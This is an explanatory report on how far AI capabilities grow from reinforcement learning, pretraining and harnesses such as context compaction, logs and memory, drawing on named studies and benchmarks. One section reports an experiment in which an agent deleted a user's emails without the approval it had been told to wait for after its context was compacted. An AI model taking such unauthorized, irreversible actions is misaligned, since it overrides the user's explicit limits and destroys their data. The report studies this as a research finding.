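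Ord used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, to estimate how much of the gain came from RL and how much from longer chains of thought. He assumed that Anthropic had started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and plotted both models' scores against the number of tokens they wrote. The reasoning model's scores at different thinking budgets lay close to a straight line, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding about the same number of points. The older model scored slightly below that line. Ord attributed this gap, measured at the same number of tokens, to RL, and the rise along the line to longer chains of thought.

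| Benchmark | Gain from RL at a fixed length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates the AIME exam. The longer reasoning chains were up to 30 times as long on MATH and more than 10 times as long on GPQA Diamond, where RL accounted for its largest share of the gain. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from RL was still much smaller than the gain from longer chains.

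Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had already looked at the same models and attributed about half of the gain to RL. They compared the older model with the newer one, with the newer model's thinking switched off. Even then, the newer model wrote about twice as much, so some of the gain they attributed to RL came from extra length.

Ord's calculation doesn't consider how the older model would have done with a single chain of thought 30 times as long as usual. If it would have repeated itself or lost track of the problem, then RL also deserves credit for most of the 28 points, because the extra tokens would have been useless without it. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to make good use of longer chains, so the 28 points depended on both RL and the extra tokens, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Ord's split is still the useful one for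 questions of cost, because users pay for 30 times the tokens however the model learned to use them.

The figures come from one pair of models released by early 2025. Ord wanted to repeat the exercise for later generations, but outsiders can't easily do so because successive public models differ in many ways besides the amount of RL. Any gains from those other changes would be wrongly counted as gains from RL.

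### What OpenAI's charts suggest about the returns to RL

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME exam, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used at inference. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but both are logarithmic and seem to cover a factor of about 100. By Ord's reading of the graphs, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

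A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps, so inference added about 30 points per step and RL about 16.5. The RL compute needed to gain the same 60 points is then

$$10^{60/16.5} \approx 10^{3.6} \approx 4{,}300$$

times the starting amount. Ord rounds the RL slope to half of the inference slope, which gives four tenfold steps, or 10,000 times. He found support in a second graph, from OpenAI's launch of o3, on which 10,000 times more RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%. That works out at 15.5 points per step, or roughly 7,400 times more RL for a gain of 60 points. The difference between 4,300 and 10,000 is small compared with the uncertainty in reading slopes from a graph with no numbers on one axis.

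Ord concludes that, as a rule of thumb, ten times more RL improves performance about as much as three times more inference. Later models seem to fit this rule. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support because it depends on Ord's assumption that RL increased tenfold again from o3 to GPT-5.

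Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord estimates that matching one of those steps would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, and so about a million times more RL compute.

Part of the reason is that RL gives a model very little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single score for the whole attempt. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

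### How the bill grows

The table shows why RL was worthwhile despite these returns while it was still small. In the table, pretraining has a cost of 1, and the cost of RL increases tenfold at each step.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

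By Ord's rule, each of these steps gives the same benefit as letting the model use three times as many tokens on each task. Which option is cheaper depends on how much people use the model. If a company spends *D* on running it, tripling the tokens adds 2*D* to the company's costs. Raising RL from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only 0.09, so RL is cheaper once *D* is above 0.045. Raising RL from 1 to 10 adds 9, so *D* has to be above 4.5, which is more than twice the total training cost before that step. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. A very popular model might therefore justify going from 1 to 10, but going from 10 to 100 would require *D* to be above 45.

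Public information is patchy on how far along this table developers are. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Using ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by about a third. In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that xAI was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

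In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind, with perhaps one more tenfold increase to come. He estimated that developers had by then increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would be impossible in the foreseeable future. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and such an increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of that size.

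Once RL takes up a large part of the training budget, RL compute can't grow much faster than the budget as a whole, so progress from it would slow down, though it need not stop. OpenAI increased RL compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, whose full versions came out four months apart. If training compute instead grows about threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the slope in OpenAI's first chart implies a gain of about 8 points a year on a test like AIME.

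That figure assumes the slope has stayed the same, which Epoch AI doubts. In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch points out that he had only a few data points and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it developed o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the training bill. Since then, developers have probably found better algorithms and built better and more varied training tasks. They have also put much effort into applying RL to new fields, which a graph of mathematics scores doesn't capture.

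Ord's estimate is very sensitive to the slope. If better methods doubled the slope to 33 points per tenfold increase in RL, a 60-point gain would take about 66 times as much RL instead of 4,300 times as much. Epoch AI cites the study by Khatri and colleagues as an example of a better algorithm more than doubling the slope, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

### What sets the ceiling and what sets the speed

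That study is the most detailed public evidence on how RL scales. Khatri and colleagues, who did most of the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models on mathematics problems. They mainly used a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They held back 1,000 problems from training and measured how often the model solved them after every 100 training steps.

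The results followed an S-shaped curve. If *R*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start and *R*(*C*) the share it solves after an amount of compute *C*, then

$$R(C) - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *A* is the score's limit with unlimited compute, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, close to the value for the researchers' best recipe, the model has made 10% of the possible gain at a third of *C*_mid, 90% at three times *C*_mid and 99% at ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a tenfold range of compute, and another tenfold increase adds almost nothing.

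This curve describes one model, one training method and one set of problems. OpenAI's scores rose over a far wider range of compute, and the company may have changed all three between o1 and o3. Further scaling depends on whether developers can keep raising the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it:

- A larger model had a much higher ceiling. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.
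- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher score in the end.
- Training on larger batches of problems had a similar effect. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early even while scores on the held-back problems kept rising.
- Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. The programs that generate and learn from the attempts compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch.

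Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. For example, one setup let the GPUs that generate attempts keep running while others updated the model. It reached about the same ceiling as the usual approach, but sooner, because fewer GPUs sat idle. The choices don't divide neatly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed, though. When the researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time, most of the changes affected speed but had little effect on the ceiling.

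The curves predicted longer runs well. In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They also found that a method can look better in a short run but have a lower ceiling, so a developer who compares methods only at small scale may pick the wrong one.

The study partly supports both Ord and Epoch. Returns level off when the model and problems stay the same, and longer chains of thought are one way to raise the ceiling, which fits Ord's view that RL and inference costs rise together. But the choice of method also mattered a great deal, as Epoch argued. The researchers worked mostly on mathematics and did not test agents that use tools over many steps, so it is unclear whether the same curves apply to agentic work, which developers now care most about.

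### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

If RL only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, it should eventually run out of them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing several open models' coverage before and after RL. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the problems were in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

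With one attempt per problem, the models did better after RL. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook the RL-trained ones on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version with RL. In a separate training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

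Both can happen at once. Suppose that before RL, a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. RL raises its success on A to 80%, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that sometimes worked on B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 1 attempt | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| After RL, 1 attempt | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Original model, 256 attempts | 100% | 92% | 96% |
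| After RL, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

RL can do this because it makes the text of successful attempts more likely. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so approaches it rarely tries and is rarely rewarded for become even less likely.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem might reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and it had produced at least one valid chain for 24 of them. The results looked the same for programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The original model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, but this check covered only two problems.

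Distillation trains a model on chains of thought written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than the original model, however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, which current RL methods don't. But a developer that already has the world's best model has no stronger one to distill from.

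By contrast, longer training in another team's project, ProRL, uncovered solution strategies that the original model did not have, according to Khatri and colleagues. The project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. The ProRL team used several techniques to keep training stable, including a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. That penalty alone is unlikely to explain why the two teams' results differ, because Yue and colleagues found that adding one made coverage worse. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could eventually take a model beyond the original's abilities, and they suggested that better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might do so.

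*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on problems that get gradually harder. Ordinary RL can't teach a model to solve problems it always fails, but training on each stage of a curriculum can make the next stage solvable at least some of the time.

In practice, the distinction between creating abilities and bringing them out matters less than it might seem. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. On long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and the original model gets each step right half of the time. It will complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 21% of the time, without having learned any new steps.

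This may be why Epoch AI and Yue and colleagues reach different conclusions. Epoch AI holds that RL has made it possible for models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Yue and colleagues found no new abilities, but they tested models on short, self-contained problems, with at most a few hundred or a thousand attempts at each.

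OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes RL mostly as bringing out what the pretrained model can already do. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, he recalls early results from 2023 that showed reasoning training "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought. If that is right, how far RL can go depends partly on how good the pretrained model is. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling for a larger model, which fits this view, though they compared only two models.

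### The supply of training tasks

More compute for RL is only useful if there are suitable tasks to train on. Each task needs an automatic check and must be hard enough that the model sometimes fails but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail and it learns nothing. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, there is the same chance that all 16 attempts succeed, and it again learns nothing.

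The useful tasks therefore change as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on several passes through about 53,000 mathematics problems. They got better results by permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. This saves compute but uses up the problems, so someone then has to supply harder ones with reliable answers.

Outside mathematics and programming, a person or another model usually has to judge the result, and judges make mistakes. These mistakes are a bigger problem in training than in ordinary use, because RL makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that fooled the judge, whereas a user who is fooled gets only one bad answer.

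Training on longer tasks takes more compute. If each attempt uses 100 times as many tokens, the same compute allows only a hundredth as many attempts, and so a hundredth as many verdicts to learn from. One remedy is to reward partial progress, but then the developer has to decide what counts as progress. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki discussed extending RL to longer tasks and to fields where results are harder to check. OpenAI is evidently working on the problem but may not have solved it.

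New tasks can also bring further gains. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, its scores in both still followed predictable curves. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks probably account for much of the recent improvement in RL. Leading developers publish little about how many tasks they have, and outsiders can't tell whether they will run short of tasks or of affordable compute first.

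### Is pretraining contributing again?

Ord's forecast depended on pretraining having stalled, which would leave inference scaling as the main way to turn more compute into better results. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that suggest the stall has ended, at least at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, another essay by Pachocki, reports how well the company's pretrained models predict text that was not in their training data.

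The measure is log-perplexity, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a recent model reached about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the recent model.

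The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Scores began to improve with GPT-5.3, and there is a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and pretraining started contributing again in 2026.

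OpenAI attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It attributes less of it to automation, but reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. The log-perplexity of an equally good model would then rise from 0.91 to about 1.01. The change could therefore have hidden real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

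The score also depends on the choice of test text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code. OpenAI acknowledges that the score is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. A company could likewise improve its score by adding more code to its training data, without making its models much better at anything else. thezvi doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small.

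Outside evidence is limited. Microsoft ran the same test on its MAI-2 Base model with the same tokenizer and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one other company has therefore brought its score well below GPT-4's, though a single result can't show when the improvement happened. Epoch AI also found that models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year on the ECI, so progress outside reasoning had slowed but not stopped.

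It is harder to establish how much a lower log-perplexity improves what people can do with a model. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems once it moved to the model that scored about 0.76. But thezvi observes that many things improve at the same time, so the lower score may not have caused the results. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The measure also misses the gains from reasoning, because a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its log-perplexity unchanged.

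Better pretraining could still allow RL to scale further. A stronger pretrained model succeeds at least occasionally on harder tasks, which makes those tasks usable for training. Better pretraining methods can produce a stronger model without raising the cost of pretraining. Using more compute does raise the cost, and scaling up both pretraining and RL tenfold still makes training ten times as expensive.

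OpenAI expects more new capabilities to appear when scores fall to about 0.68 to 0.7, and thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. It bases the second forecast largely on what happened in mathematics, but checking a proof is much quicker than testing an idea about pretraining, which requires training models. No one knows how low the score can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. OpenAI expects the score to improve more slowly near that limit, although it thinks each small improvement there will bring a larger gain in ability.

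## How much do tools, memory and better harnesses add?

Pretraining and RL change the model itself, while a harness changes what the model can read and do, and what it keeps from one step to the next. Building a better harness usually costs far less than training a model, so large gains from harnesses would support the view that current models are still heavily constrained.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

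*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for improvements of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with compute *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

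Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so on these tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching Toolformer to use them took about 0.1% of its training compute and didn't increase the compute needed to run it. Having a checker choose the best of 100 answers improved results on a mathematics benchmark as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

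A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. A calculator, for example, only helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure. They left open how much several enhancements would add when combined. Leading developers now rarely publish their training compute, so recent measurements of harnesses are mostly in benchmark points.

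### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells as text, chooses an action and receives the new grid. It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. If a typical person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for the level is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

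A model that needs twice as many actions as a person on a level scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the last level is worth six times as much as the first.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on unpublished games, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

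The harnesses differ in what they send back to the model before each action. The Standard harness sends the earlier grids and the model's visible replies, but discards its private chain of thought. It also drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters, or about 40 grids. The model can write notes in its replies, but it has to keep repeating them or they will be dropped with the old turns. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

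ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
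| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort, and it was cheaper at every level. Astra also did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most reasoning.

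In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its work in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and replacing truncation with compaction raised its score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth. Without that reasoning, the model had to work out the game again before every action.

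### Was the ability hidden?

Astra could play these games, but the Standard harness kept deleting information the model needed. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already kept the model's reasoning and compacted long conversations, so OpenAI's customers had access to this ability even though the standard test didn't show it.

The harness also explains only part of Astra's result, since GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two settings was still far from solving the public games. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

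ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games with it. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less fair, but he accepts this if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

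### Which part of the harness made the difference?

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, changing one part of the harness at a time.

| What the harness did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dropped the oldest turns and invited the model to take notes (Standard) | 9 |
| Summarised old turns and invited notes | 63 |
| Summarised old turns without inviting notes | 36 |
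| Summarised old turns and kept the model's reasoning, without inviting notes (Provider Adapter) | 72 |

Summaries and notes together recovered most of the difference without keeping the model's private reasoning. However, each harness had only one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap between the two harnesses. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. The third row is especially uncertain, because replacing one failed run lowered its average from 50 to 36.

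Lencevicius also ran a much larger controlled test. A model saw a fact early in a task and needed it later, after the harness had dropped the part of the history that contained it. The model succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in 15 of 200 (7.5%) when it couldn't, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. Inviting it to take notes raised that rate to 28.5%. Whenever its notes contained the fact, the model used it correctly, so the difficulty was knowing beforehand what to write down.

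### What context compaction loses

Compaction has the same difficulty, since the summary has to leave most things out before anyone knows which will matter. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to side constraints, by which they mean instructions about how to do a task, such as "don't delete any emails until I confirm".

In the first experiment, an agent was told to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user approved. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes deleted emails even when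 it could still read the instruction.

The researchers then put 15 constraints into long conversations, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, the methods they tested kept only 17% of the constraints. The best summariser, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Retention was worse with longer histories. In the tool-use sessions, it reached around 90% with a history of 10,000 tokens, but fell as the history grew to 100,000.

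Most of the summarisers were fairly small open models, and the researchers built many of the long histories by joining unrelated conversations, so the products of leading companies may do better. The problem also looks fixable, since more than 90% of the constraints survived when Wang and colleagues used a separate step to collect them and add them to the summary. This works for instructions, which are easier to recognise than a minor detail on page 3 of a report that will turn out to matter on page 40.

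### Running code and searching files

Another way to deal with a full context is to save everything in a file and let the model search it. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a log of every action and grid in an ARC-AGI-3 game. An agent can send the harness a search term and receive the matching lines, or send a short program and receive its output. A log can be more than 300,000 lines long, but only these results enter the context.

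With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, Fox and colleagues added tools in stages:

| Tools available, with the log | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for text | 27.2% |
| Also running Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

The same agent with all these tools but no log scored 24.0%. A log the model could only read, or the tools without a log, therefore gave about 23 or 24%, and combining the tools with the log added 17 points.

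In one game, the player controls two blocks that move through a maze. The agent used its log to work out the rules, wrote a program that simulated them, and searched for a route of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. On games where the current grid shows nearly everything the player needs to know, the agent did well with or without the log.

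The log also made context size much less important. When Fox and colleagues made the harness compact the history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, only the agent without the log did worse.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows an even larger difference. It scored 30.16% in the official test in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an almost perfect score for the same model with a command line, a search tool and a log based on PRO-LONG. Strands makes the harness and ran the test itself. It also used the 25 public games, whereas the official score comes from other games, so the difference between the scores doesn't reliably measure what the tools added.

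Agents can now also write their own tools. When ARC Prize ran Astra with PRO-LONG, the model wrote a separate set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes and later added others for fighting and for predicting patrols. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of such systems, points out that the human-designed harness still controls which code the agent may run and keep.

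### Memory across sessions

A log can also carry information from one session to the next. A model normally starts each session knowing only what it learned in training and what the harness gives it. The harness can save notes, summaries or a full record for the model to read or search in later sessions. This eases the lack of long-term memory, one of the constraints Aschenbrenner listed in 2024.

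Fox and colleagues tested this with NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and one game can take more than 10,000 actions. Each agent played five games in a row. The score is based on how often human players who get as far as the agent go on to win. In the first game, when there was nothing to remember, the log helped only slightly. After five games, agents using GPT-5.6 had an average best score of 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi K3, an open model, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%.

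Comparing best scores is fair here because both versions had five attempts. But all five games used the same random seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon. Some of the gain may come from remembering that particular dungeon, which is less useful than learning to play better in new ones. An office agent would benefit from both kinds of learning, since many facts about a workplace stay the same from week to week.

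### Using a computer through its screen

Many programs offer no convenient way for other software to control them. With computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action such as a mouse click or typing. This lets it work with almost any program a person can use, though it may take dozens of steps to do what one command could. *LongHorizon-Harness* combines clicks and typing with a command line for files and scripts.

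Short tasks of this kind are no longer very hard for AI agents. A typical task on OSWorld-Verified, an older benchmark, takes a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed scores of 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best agent in August.

Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back expenses. It must read a tutorial, find the right amounts in a set of messy receipts, check emails and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them.

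At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. It could use the buttons and menus, but agents often lost track of instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

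Simple changes to the harness made a modest difference. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, letting Claude Opus 4.8 send several actions at once raised its completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6%. The same change raised the rate for the previous version, Opus 4.7, from 13.9% to 18.2%. Increasing the step limit from 150 to 500 didn't help GPT-5.5, which completed 13% of the tasks with either limit.

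Newer models have raised the completion rate more. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI listed two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 31.4% and 44.3%, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, says the lower one came from Snorkel's own run and warns that the benchmark's second release in August changed some tasks and the grading. The completion rate has therefore probably risen by at least 10 points since June, but the best agents still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

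### Several agents on one task

A harness can also run several agents together. Typically, a main agent writes instructions for another copy of the model, which works in its own context and sends back a result. The main agent then doesn't have to read everything the copy read, and several parts of a job can run at the same time.

The drawback is that each agent has only the information the others pass on. If the main agent leaves out a constraint, its helper can't take it into account. The system in *Harness as a Language* (2026) reduces this risk by giving a new agent the previous agent's full history and an instruction to search it instead of guessing.

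On ARC-AGI-3, extra agents had no clear advantage. Fox and colleagues compared their single agent, PRO-LONG, with Arcgentica, a harness in which a main agent directs four others. With Claude Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4% and Arcgentica 39.0%. With GPT-5.5, a different harness with two helper agents scored 45.1%, slightly more than PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. These harnesses differ in many other ways, and scores vary between runs, so differences of 3 or 4 points are weak evidence. A game in which each move depends on the last also gives agents little work to divide. Extra agents should help more with jobs that split into independent parts, such as reading a hundred contracts.

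### Do gains from harnesses last?

Models often learn in training to do what earlier models could do only with a harness or a special prompt. Reasoning models, for example, write out a chain of thought without being asked. Something similar may be happening on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 needed PRO-LONG's tools and log to reach 41.2% on the public games, and in September Astra scored 62.7% on the unpublished games without either. If this continues, a good harness will mainly give users later models' abilities a little early.

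The improvement may partly come from training on similar games. Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the previous record on the benchmark in July, and Anthropic didn't explain how. According to The Decoder, targeted training data and reinforcement learning are plausible causes. If so, the models would have learned some skills specific to these games, and the harness would still be useful elsewhere.

Harness gains may also compound. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so they learn to rely on both. A model that has practised writing summaries, searching logs and delegating work should get more out of a harness with those features than an older model would. This may be why Astra almost solved the benchmark in the Provider Adapter, though a generally stronger model could have done so without such practice.

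PRO-LONG offers a small test of the two possibilities. Its log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for each of the three models Fox and colleagues tested: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The gain was still large for Fable 5, the strongest of the three. It can't stay that large on this benchmark, because a model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 more points.

Whether a gain lasts probably depends on what the harness provides. A model can learn through training to plan, take notes and check its work, but it still needs access to a customer's files or this morning's email to know what they say. In Lencevicius's test, a model that had lost a fact and couldn't look it up had to guess, and a better model would have had to as well. Access to information should therefore remain valuable after models have learned these skills.

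### Do models have a large unused reserve of ability?

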